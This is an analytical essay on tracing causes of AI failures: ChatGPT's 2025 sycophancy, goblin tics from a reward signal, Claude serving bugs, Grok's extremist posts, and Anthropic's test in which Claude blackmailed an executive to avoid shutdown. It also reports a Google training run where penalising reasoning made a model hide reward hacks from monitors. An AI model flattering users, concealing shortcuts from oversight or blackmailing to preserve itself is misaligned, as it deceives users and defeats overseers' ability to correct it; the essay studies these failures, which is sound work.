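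A list of errors still doesn't show how they combine. "Steps 3 and 7" would be the right list for the museum question, but it would also be right for a trace where correcting either step was enough. Causal Agent Replay is meant to distinguish such traces by changing steps, rerunning the rest and calculating Shapley values. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) explains that the method uses these values to detect steps that duplicate or reinforce each other's effects. So far, its developer has validated it only on two artificial models of cause and effect, not on real agents.

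Testing combinations of steps directly takes many runs. A trace with 66 steps has 2,145 pairs of steps, and five reruns of each pair would take 10,725 runs. If reading the trace first narrows the candidates to five steps, testing all ten pairs takes only 50 runs.

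## ChatGPT's flattery and its goblins: behaviour traced to reward signals

A faulty step in a trace can explain one failed run, but when a chatbot behaves oddly in millions of conversations, the cause is more likely to be in its training. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has published investigations of two such cases. In April 2025, an update made ChatGPT flatter its users, and from November 2025, a series of models mentioned goblins more and more often. OpenAI traced each behaviour to a reward signal, but the evidence is much stronger for the goblins.

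### An update that flattered everyone

OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, over 24 and 25 April 2025. Users soon complained of absurd praise. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This is *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with users or praising them more than the facts justify.

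By Sunday, OpenAI knew the update had gone wrong. Late that night, its staff changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced the flattery. On Monday, they began restoring the previous version for everyone, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI first explained the behaviour in a short post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on Tuesday 29 April, blaming too much focus on short-term feedback from users. It published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on Friday 2 May. In a commentary with the same title, the developer Willison (2025) compared this second account to a good postmortem of an outage, except that the incident was a bug in a personality.

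### How separate changes could weaken a reward signal

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, each with new post-training. Its engineers often test many small adjustments separately, combine them into one model and evaluate that model for launch. The April update combined changes to the use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains from earlier conversations) and the freshness of the training data, among others. The user-feedback change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers.

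OpenAI believes that these changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". On this account, the tendency to flatter already existed, and the primary signal had been masking it.

Suppose, for example, that the model's total reward is a weighted average of the primary signal and user feedback. The model can give a plain answer or a flattering one, and the flattering one scores 2 points lower on the primary signal but 4 points higher on user feedback.

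| Version | Weight of user feedback | Flattering answer's advantage | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0% | −2 | Plain |
| Memory added | 0% | −2 | Plain |
| Feedback added | 20% | −2 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.2 = −0.8 | Plain |
| Both added | 20% | −2 × 0.8 + 9 × 0.2 = +0.2 | Flattering |
| Feedback added with too much weight | 40% | −2 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.4 = +0.4 | Flattering |

In the fourth row, memory lets the model make its flattery more personal, so users like it more and flattery's advantage on user feedback rises from 4 points to 9. This is an interaction, because neither change does harm alone. But in the last row, user feedback alone produces flattery because it is weighted too heavily.

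The public accounts differ over which of these happened. OpenAI's second explanation resembles the fourth row. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who with their colleagues at the *New York Times* interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, give an account closer to the last row. They report that teams met on the Monday, examined what had gone into the update and found a single cause, which was too much weight on exchanges that users liked. OpenAI's first explanation also mentions only feedback.

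The second explanation has gaps too. Memory and fresher data aren't reward signals, and OpenAI doesn't explain how they would weaken one. OpenAI has seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but has no evidence that this happens broadly. It's also unclear whether the use of thumbs data was new. Willison took this to be the first time it had influenced the model in this way, but OpenAI's first post describes such feedback as an ordinary part of how the company teaches its models. Perhaps the new element was a separate signal with its own weight.

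### Why the tests passed

The combined model went through several kinds of test before launch. The *offline evaluations*, which run the model on fixed sets of questions, covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users rather than ordinary requests, such as a user asking for an opinion on a café.

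None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, even though the Model Spec, OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI was already working on such tests, and its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

Good scores on other tests can't replace a direct test for the unwanted behaviour. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Ibrahim and colleagues trained five models to sound warmer. The training raised the models' error rates on consequential tasks by 10 to 30 percentage points and made them affirm users' false beliefs more often, but their scores on standard benchmarks hardly fell.

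OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users who tried the new model with those of other users. The company looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people used ChatGPT. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a handful of candidate versions reached this stage, and that staff called the winner HH. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily.

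This test couldn't independently check the new reward signal, because both used thumbs ratings. A model that learns to flatter because flattery earns a thumbs-up will do better in the test the more it flatters. Experiments by Cheng and colleagues with 2,405 participants, also covered in the review by Wu, Li and colleagues, likewise found that people preferred assistants that validated them. Participants trusted these assistants more, even though the validating advice made them more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict.

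The A/B test may even have contributed to the flattery. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users instead of helping them* compares such tests to a simple form of reinforcement learning that updates the model only after a good result. A company that releases an update only if more users come back does the same with whole models. Choosing one of a handful of candidates puts much weaker pressure on behaviour than a full training run, but the company repeats the choice with every release.

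### What the expert testers noticed

Before each launch, experienced staff also talk to the new model at length, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some of them felt this model's behaviour was slightly off, but its results on OpenAI's other tests were good. OpenAI launched the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But a member of the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

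Both accounts could be accurate if the Slack discussion never became part of the formal test results. But they suggest different fixes. If nobody had recognised the problem, the fix is a sycophancy test, but if the responsible team had recognised it and lost the argument, a new test helps only if a bad result can stop a launch. OpenAI announced both fixes, adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and saying it would now block launches over behaviour problems, even when the evidence is qualitative and A/B tests look good.

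### The experiment that would settle it

OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and wrote only that each change "may have played a part". It has published no ablation that isolates the combination. The public evidence on how much each version flattered is thin:

| Version | Evidence about flattery |
|---|---|
| Previous model | Also too flattering, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries |
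| One change added | Looked beneficial, apparently without a test for flattery |
| Some of the changes added | None |
| All changes added | Noticeably more flattering |

OpenAI would need results for the second row to show an interaction. It reported that each change had looked beneficial individually, but its launch process had no sycophancy test, so each change had probably done well on tests of other things. User feedback alone might have produced just as much flattery without anyone measuring it.

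The rollback was a crude ablation, since it removed all the changes at once. It supports the conclusion that something in the update made the flattery worse, but it can't show which change did so, or whether several were needed. It also didn't end the flattery. The previous version, GG, dated from late March, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among these. They report that OpenAI didn't want to go back further because GG had improved ChatGPT's mathematics, science and coding. So some of the flattery came from changes made before April, which an investigation of the April update alone would miss.

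A proper ablation might not have required new training. OpenAI's engineers had tested the changes separately and, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, had also made many candidate models with slightly different recipes. If the company had kept these models, it could have tested each one for sycophancy and compared those with and without the new reward signal. It may have done this privately.

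The best-supported conclusion is that the user-feedback signal contributed to the flattery. All the accounts identify user feedback as a cause, and Wu, Li and colleagues cite work by Sharma and colleagues in which people often gave higher ratings to answers that matched their stated views. It remains unknown whether the signal could have caused the flattery without the other changes.

### Counting goblins

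The second case began after OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to include those words in the check. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The words appeared in metaphors, and one "little goblin" in an answer could be charming. Nobody was very alarmed, and OpenAI didn't search seriously for a cause until GPT-5.4, when the words became much more common.

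This time, the investigators looked at where the goblins appeared. ChatGPT then offered a choice of personalities, each with its own system prompt. The prompt for the "Nerdy" personality described an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise" mentor who undercuts pretension through playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". The rate of mentions was therefore

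(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78

times as high with Nerdy as without it. OpenAI took this as evidence against a simple explanation, that the model had picked up a fashion from the internet, because such a habit should have spread more evenly.

The concentration doesn't show that training was responsible. The prompt asked for playfulness, which might have led any model to mention goblins. People who choose a nerdy chatbot may also talk more about fantasy games. A third of the mentions came from conversations without the Nerdy prompt.

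### The reward that favoured creatures

The investigators next used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare answers from the model's reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. Comparing answers to the same task ruled out the subject of the conversation as an explanation. The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, it tended to give higher scores to the answers with those words.

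A reward signal unrelated to goblins would favour them in about half of the datasets. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets, but the smallest number that yields 76.2% is 21, with the signal favouring creatures in 16 of them. If the datasets were independent, an unrelated signal would favour creatures in at least 16 of 21 only about 1.3% of the time. The investigators were looking for whichever signal stood out, which makes a coincidence somewhat more likely. But the signal they found was also the one that rewarded the personality where the goblins were concentrated, so a coincidence seems improbable.

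It is less certain that the signal rewarded the creatures themselves. Answers that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways too, and the signal may have rewarded those instead. The investigators could have tested this by replacing "goblin" with a duller word and rescoring the otherwise unchanged answer. This needs no retraining, but OpenAI doesn't report doing it. If the signal rewards playfulness in general, deleting goblins from the training data may only lead the model to mention another creature instead.

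### How the goblins spread

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the model had the Nerdy prompt. To find out why goblins also appeared elsewhere, the investigators tracked how often the model mentioned goblins during training, with and without the prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion, though the rate without the prompt started lower.

OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from Nerdy answers to ordinary ones. This is plausible because training a model on one prompt can change its answers to others. But the two rates would also rise together if something else in training encouraged goblin mentions in all answers. A stricter test would be to retrain the model without the Nerdy reward and check whether mentions still rose in ordinary answers.

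There was a second route by which the habit could spread. Companies often reuse a model's own answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning. If the Nerdy reward makes goblins more common in those answers, more goblins enter the examples, and the next round of fine-tuning makes the model still more likely to mention them. A search through the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons used in the same way. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

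This feedback loop can continue after its original cause is gone. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions by GPT-5.4 Thinking, one version of the model, then fell. GPT-5.5 never had the personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, even when OpenAI left the Nerdy conversations out of the comparison. According to OpenAI, this happened because GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Removing the prompt eliminated the setting in which goblins were most common, but it didn't undo what the models had learned or remove the examples the next model was learning from.

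The table separates what OpenAI measured from what it inferred.

| Link in the explanation | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Goblins became more common after GPT-5.1 | Word counts | Measured |
| They clustered in the Nerdy personality | Shares of responses and mentions | Measured |
| The Nerdy reward gave creature answers higher scores | Pairs of answers to the same task | Measured, though other playful features may explain it |
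| The reward made the model mention creatures more | How reinforcement learning works | Inferred |
| The habit spread to answers without the prompt | Both rates rose in proportion | Inferred |
| Fine-tuning examples passed it to GPT-5.5 | Creature words in the examples | Presence measured, effect inferred |

OpenAI removed the reward signal from training and filtered out data containing creature words. These repairs came too late for GPT-5.5, so the company added an instruction in Codex to avoid goblins. It also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, which lets any user run a small ablation. The comparison can show how well the instruction masks the habit, but not where the habit came from.

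The stronger test of OpenAI's diagnosis is whether models trained after the repairs still have the habit, but OpenAI's account doesn't include this result. Even if the goblins disappeared, that wouldn't show whether the reward or the recycled examples had mattered more, because OpenAI changed both.

### Why the goblins were easier to trace

Neither investigation included a published retraining experiment, but the goblin trace is more conclusive because a program can count the word "goblin" in millions of answers. To measure flattery, someone has to judge whether the praise was deserved, and Wu, Li and colleagues stress that counting phrases can't show this.

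The goblin investigators could also compare conversations with and without the Nerdy reward, both in use and during training, because the reward applied to only one personality. OpenAI released the April 2025 changes to everybody as a bundle, and its public account includes no comparison between users who had only some of them.

A third advantage was that the investigators could see how each reward signal had scored individual training answers. This let them trace an unwanted word to the reward that favoured it without training a new model. A similar search might have worked for sycophancy. Investigators could have taken pairs of answers to the same question, one flattering and one not, and checked which signals scored the flattering one higher. This would have shown whether the thumbs signal favoured flattery and how much the primary signal counteracted it. It would not have shown how all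 the changes acted together in training, which is hard to determine without some form of ablation.

The flattery claim is also harder to establish. OpenAI had to connect the goblins to one reward, whereas its explanation of the flattery depends on several changes together having an effect that none had alone. The goblins were mostly harmless, so investigators could spend months on them while the models stayed in use. The flattery affected a service with 500 million weekly users, and OpenAI was right to remove the whole update within days, even though this did little to separate the causes.

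### A penalty that hid the evidence

The goblin investigation depended on a reward leaving visible signs in the model's writing, but training can also remove such signs. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe an accident at Google involving *reward hacking*, in which a model uses a shortcut to get a high score without doing the task properly. A coding model might write a program that passes the tests but doesn't work. Google penalised such shortcuts, but in one training run it accidentally also applied the penalty to the model's reasoning, the notes it writes before answering.

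Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives figures from this run, which was small and not part of any publicly released model. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

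If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. The number the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, and the number it did mention would have fallen only from 89 to 80. So the drop in mentioned shortcuts can't explain most of the fall in suspicious words. The model still mentioned most of its shortcuts, but presumably in fewer or milder words.

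*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from the report about a similar run in which the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which supports the conclusion that pressure on the reasoning caused the decline in mentions. The comparison is close to an ablation, but the runs were not identical, so other differences may have contributed.

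Here the fault removed some of the evidence an investigator would use to find it. Anyone who monitored this run by searching the reasoning for talk of hacks would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half when it was growing. Google found the discrepancy by also examining the solutions, which the model could not make look honest by describing them differently. Dragan and Popa cite the accident as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

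## Faults outside the model: degraded Claude answers and Grok's extremist posts

Faults in the serving software, the product or its instructions can also change a chatbot's behaviour while the model stays the same. Anthropic blamed such faults for two long declines in the quality of its chatbot Claude, in 2025 and 2026, and xAI blamed one for antisemitic posts by its chatbot Grok in July 2025. Such faults should be easier to trace than flattery or goblins, since testing a repair needs no retraining, but Anthropic still needed weeks to trace them.

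### Three bugs in Claude's servers

Anthropic runs Claude on Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon Trainium chips. Customers use it through Anthropic's own service or through the cloud platforms Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three bugs that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025.

| Bug | Active | Models affected | Where |
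|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August to 4 September, slightly longer on some platforms | Sonnet 4 | Mainly Anthropic's own service |
| Corrupted output | 25 August to 2 September | Opus 4 and 4.1 (until 28 August), Sonnet 4 | Anthropic's own service |
| Faulty choice of the next word | From 25 or 26 August to 4 September (Haiku 3.5) or 12 September (Opus 3) | Haiku 3.5, probably some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Anthropic's own service |

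The first bug sent some requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version of Sonnet 4 that could read much longer texts. At first, this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, the way the service spreads requests over its servers, and many more requests were misrouted. The share peaked at 16% two days later. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message misrouted, while on Bedrock the share of requests never exceeded 0.18%. After one message had gone to the wrong server, later messages in the conversation usually went there too, so the bug could affect one user repeatedly and another not at all.

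The second bug, a wrong setting on the TPU servers, occasionally gave a high probability to words or characters that should almost never appear. As a result, some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained obvious syntax errors.

The third bug, the hardest to understand, was in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. It affected how the serving software chooses the next token (a word or part of a word). The software keeps just enough of the most probable tokens for their probabilities to add up to a threshold such as 0.99, then picks one of them at random. Finding the most probable tokens exactly is slow when the model is spread over many chips, so Anthropic used a faster approximate method that was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely tokens. Because of the bug, the method returned completely wrong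 results for some models and some numbers of simultaneous requests, and could drop the most probable token.

The compiler bug had existed for some time without doing this harm. In December 2024, Anthropic had noticed that Claude sometimes dropped the most probable token when the randomness setting was zero, and had added a workaround for this separate problem. It arose because some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit ones, so different steps could give different results for which token was the most probable. On 26 August 2025, engineers rewrote this code. They believed they had fixed the cause, so they removed the workaround, which had also been hiding the compiler bug.

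This is masking, as with the clinic's distances in miles. The engineers replaced a workaround with what they thought was a proper repair, which is normally good practice, and the answers got worse. Reverting to the old code restored the workaround. The lasting repair was to switch to the exact method, which had become fast enough to use.

### Why it took weeks to separate the bugs

In the last week of August, any of the three bugs could have affected a Sonnet 4 user. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, so the complaints contradicted one another and looked like random variation. On 2 September, Anthropic rolled back the change that was corrupting output, but the complaints continued because the other two bugs were still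 active.

Anthropic identified the problems gradually. On 9 September, it listed two bugs as resolved in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), and said it was still investigating complaints about Opus 4.1. Three days later, it added that the second bug had also affected Opus 3. It announced after that update, more than five weeks after the first bug appeared, that it had found the root causes.

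The company's tests didn't detect the decline that users reported. At first, it would have been hard to detect. Suppose an evaluation has 1,000 questions and Claude normally answers 80% correctly. A bug affecting 0.8% of requests would lower the score by 0.64 points even if every misrouted request led to a wrong answer, and chance alone moves such a score by about 1.3 points either way. The actual drop would be smaller, because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

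At the peak, 16% of requests could have lowered an evaluation's score by up to 13 points, but only if the evaluation's requests took the same route as customers' requests. Anthropic was not running its quality evaluations continuously on the live service and promised to start doing so. It also promised evaluations that more reliably distinguish a working system from a broken one.

Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, so they often couldn't examine the answers that had gone wrong. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change, because Anthropic had no clear way to match complaints to recent changes.

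The compiler bug was hard to diagnose, even for engineers who knew where to look, because it came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the code there as a precaution.

The three bugs were separate, but two of them did most of their damage only in combination with another change. The routing bug alone affected 0.8% of requests, and the load-balancing change apparently did no harm alone, but their interaction affected up to twenty times as many requests. The compiler bug did its damage only after the workaround was removed. An engineer trying to prevent a recurrence would therefore have at least five things to examine, although the incident is usually described as three bugs.

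### Claude Code's six bad weeks

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code complained that it had become forgetful, repetitive and less intelligent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product. The model had not changed, and customers who called it directly from their own programs were unaffected.

| Change | Active | Models affected | Effect |
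|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Less thinking before each answer |
| Bug in clearing old reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool |
| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Worse code |

The first change was a deliberate trade-off. Claude Code has an effort setting that controls how long the model reasons. At the "high" setting, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen, so Anthropic changed the default to "medium". In Anthropic's own tests, medium effort made the model slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks. Users could change the setting back, but most kept the default, even after Anthropic made the setting more visible. Anthropic reversed the change when customers said they would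 rather wait. Testing the code could not have settled whether the change was a fault, because that depends on what users want.

The second change was meant to save money. Claude Code normally sends the model's earlier reasoning back with each request, so that the model has a record of why it made its previous edits. The servers cache a processed copy of recent conversations, which makes the next request cheaper, but they delete the copy when a conversation has been idle for a while. Anthropic decided that if a user returned after more than an hour, Claude Code would discard the old reasoning once, since the servers would have to process the whole conversation again anyway. Because of a bug, it kept discarding reasoning at every later turn, so the model continued working with less and less record of its reasons. If the user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of a task, Claude Code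 discarded even the reasoning for that task.

The same bug probably caused another complaint that seemed unrelated to forgetfulness, that people were reaching their usage limits too quickly. Dropping the reasoning changed the conversation, so the cached copy no longer matched and each request took more computation.

The bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test, and staff who used the product every day, partly because it appeared only in conversations that had been idle for an hour. An unrelated change in how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning also suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the public version. Anthropic doesn't say how many customers this change also protected. A separate internal experiment with message queues made the bug harder to reproduce. The company took more than a week to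 confirm the cause. Afterwards, it asked two models to review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the related code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

### A 3% loss that the first tests missed

Anthropic introduced the third change with Opus 4.7, which tends to write a lot. The company added an instruction to the system prompt to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and to limit final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality.

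After the complaints, engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. On one evaluation, both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored 3% lower with the length instruction, so Anthropic removed it. The company doesn't say how many questions this evaluation had, or how many lines and evaluations it tried. With enough tries, a 3% drop will eventually appear by chance, though chance is a less likely explanation when the drop appears with two models. Removing the line was sensible even on weak evidence, because it had been there for only four days.

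Anthropic also writes that the instruction did its harm "in combination with other prompt changes", which would mean the changes interacted. Removing one line can't establish this, because it doesn't show how much harm the instruction does without the other changes. The results count slightly against another possible interaction, between the instruction and Opus 4.7's wordiness. Anthropic says that writing at length helps that model with hard problems, so a word limit might have hurt it more than its predecessor, but the reported loss was the same for both.

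### How far the three changes overlapped

Only the first two of the three changes were ever active at the same time, from 26 March to 7 April, although InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) calls all three overlapping. The third began six days after Anthropic fixed the second, and users probably took it for more of the same trouble. Between 11 and 15 April, none of the three should have affected anyone with an up-to-date version. Complaints from those days could point to a fourth cause, but Anthropic hasn't published complaints by date.

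The first two changes could also have interacted, since both left the model with less reasoning to work from. A model that thinks briefly might depend more on its earlier reasoning, so losing it would do extra damage, or it might produce so little that losing it hardly matters. The dates cover all four combinations needed to test this: neither change before 4 March, lower effort alone until 26 March, both until 7 April, and the caching bug alone for three more days.

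Other things also changed during those weeks, so a better comparison would use conversations from the same days. Some users had set the effort to high themselves, and some conversations had never been idle for an hour. These two conditions divide the conversations into four groups, and comparing the groups would show whether the two faults interacted. Anthropic records the effort setting, so it could probably make this comparison, but it has not published one.

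### A user's logs and a possible fourth cause

On 2 April, while the first two faults were active, Stella Laurenzo, a director at the chip company AMD, filed a public complaint based on logs of work with Claude Code. According to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*, her analysis covered 6,852 sessions and 234,760 tool calls. She concluded that Claude Code had become much worse at complex engineering and blamed updates from February.

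Anthropic later agreed that Claude Code had got worse, but the three causes it identified don't explain a decline starting in February, because the first change came on 4 March. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February, so part of the decline in the logs may reflect the move to a new model. The February date may also be wrong, or there may have been another fault.

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code at Anthropic, gave some evidence for another fault when he answered a different user on the forum Hacker News under the name bcherny. The user's sessions had run at high effort throughout, so the lower default could not explain their problems. Cherny suspected "adaptive thinking", a feature that lets the model decide how much to reason at each turn. The model had done no reasoning in the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number and a list of software packages,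 while the turns with long reasoning were correct.

That is a correlation in a few turns from one user, and Cherny said the company was still investigating. He also gave a setting that turns the feature off, so any user could run an ablation. The postmortem doesn't mention adaptive thinking, either as a cause or as something Anthropic had ruled out. Yet Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the postmortem documented the causes "in full".

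Laurenzo's logs recorded long sessions of real work, which gave them an advantage over Anthropic's tests, which at first reproduced none of the problems. But users see only the service's output. They can use logs to find when the answers got worse and what else changed around that time, but testing the causes usually requires control of the servers or the prompt. In both years, Anthropic said users' reports helped it find the bugs.

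### Sixteen hours of old instructions

On the social network X, Grok replies to people who mention it in a post. On 8 July 2025, it began praising Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that when a user asked which historical figure could best "deal with" Jewish people, Grok named Hitler.

xAI explained the incident in a statement a few days later. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to code that prepares Grok's input had accidentally added a set of old instructions to what the model received. xAI noticed the posts the next morning and switched the account off at 3:13 p.m., some 16 hours after the update. The company normally tests a new model alone and then again when connected to the X account, with its system prompt and tools. Those tests couldn't help here if the update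 changed the instructions after the tests were over.

The old instructions had eleven lines. Most were harmless, such as a request to reply in the language of the post. xAI ran "multiple ablations and experiments" to find the harmful ones and identified three: that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", that it should reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and that it should reply like a human and "keep it engaging". xAI said these lines led Grok to join in with hateful threads when it should have refused.

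xAI published no results from the ablations, so it isn't clear how the three lines combined. If the engineers started with all eleven lines, and removing any one of the three stopped the posts, then Grok needed all three and they interacted. If they started with none, and adding any one of the three produced the posts, then each line was enough and the three overlapped. The difference matters to anyone writing a new prompt, because in the second case a single such line would be dangerous.

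Outsiders can't easily check the diagnosis either. xAI publishes Grok's system prompts, but Willison found that the line about offending people had never appeared in them. Michigan Public reports that xAI also removed a different line, about "politically incorrect" claims, from the public prompt. xAI's statement doesn't mention that line, so readers can't tell whether it contributed.

### Whether the cause was independent of the model

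xAI wrote that the root cause was "independent of the underlying language model". This is reasonable if it means only that nobody had changed the model and that the trigger was in other code. xAI said that no other service using its models was affected. That comparison is weak, since other services presumably weren't replying to hateful threads on X. Better evidence comes from the repair. xAI deleted the instructions, simulated the posts and threads that had set Grok off, and reported that the problem was gone. If so, the same model in the same threads behaved acceptably without the old lines.

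But the statement is wrong, or at least unsupported, if it means the model played no part. The instructions asked for a blunt, engaging reply in the tone of the post, and never mentioned Jews or Hitler. A model that refuses to write hate speech in any tone would have done little harm under the same instructions.

| | Without the old instructions | With the old instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's model | Acceptable, according to xAI's simulations | Extremist posts |
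| A model that firmly refuses hate speech | Presumably acceptable | No published test |

xAI's evidence covers only the top row. To show that the cause was independent of the model, it would have to give the same instructions and threads to other models and get similar posts.

The available evidence suggests that the model itself contributed to the posts. xAI said that the instructions steered Grok to ignore its "core values", but how easily a few lines of text can do that depends largely on training. xAI's owner, Elon Musk, said at the time that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The same article reports that some posts contained Nazi references that no user had asked for, which imitation of users doesn't fully explain. Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* says that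 a combination of factors, including the training data, was more likely than a bad prompt alone, though it acknowledges that nobody outside xAI had enough information to know.

Models also differ widely in how they handle such material. The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, tested six of them between August and October 2025. The Algemeiner's *ADL Ranks Grok as the Worst AI Chatbot at Detecting Antisemitism* reports scores of 80 for Claude, 57 for ChatGPT and 21 for Grok, the lowest. The tests came after the incident and mostly tested whether models recognised extremism, so they can't show what Claude would have posted with Grok's old instructions.

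The incident is therefore best described as an interaction between the instructions, the model and the threads it was answering. Deleting the instructions was the right first repair because it was quick and it worked, but it did not change the model, and other text could still trigger unwanted behaviour. Within days, users found that the newly released Grok 4 would give its surname as "Hitler". It had searched the web for information about itself and found the jokes about MechaHitler, so the first failure had become part of the input that caused the second. According to Willison (2025), xAI then instructed Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity, and later had to add the words "even when asked".

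## Why Claude blackmailed in tests: competing explanations tried by retraining

Grok 4 found the jokes about MechaHitler by searching the web, but during pretraining a model can also absorb what people write about AI. In May 2026, Anthropic gave this as part of its explanation for why Claude, in a well-known test, blackmailed a fictional executive to prevent its own shutdown. Its researchers tested the explanation by retraining models, which OpenAI did not report doing for the flattery or the goblins. They found several repairs that work, but it is harder to tell from these what originally caused the blackmail.

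### The 5 p.m. shutdown

The blackmail result comes from Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, which covers 16 models from several companies. The model plays Alex, an AI that handles a company's email and can send messages without approval. It reads that an executive, Kyle Johnson, will shut it down at 5 p.m. and that he is having an affair. The designers ruled out honest ways to prevent the shutdown. For example, the emails imply that staff have already failed to change Johnson's mind and that nobody can reach the chief executive in time. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Johnson in 96% of runs.

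Anthropic also varied the scenario. In some versions, the model had instructions to serve American interests while the company was moving towards a global outlook, so their goals conflicted. Other versions had no such conflict, or no plan to replace the model.

| Model | Neither | Threat of replacement only | Threat and goal conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 0% | 86% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 25% | 79% |
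| GPT-4.1 | 0% | about 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | about 0% | 9% |

The threat alone was enough to make Opus 4 blackmail. GPT-4.1 may have needed both the threat and a goal conflict, but Anthropic gives no blackmail rates for a goal conflict alone. These ablations show which parts of the scenario set off the blackmail, but not why training produced models that react this way.

### Three explanations and the evidence for one

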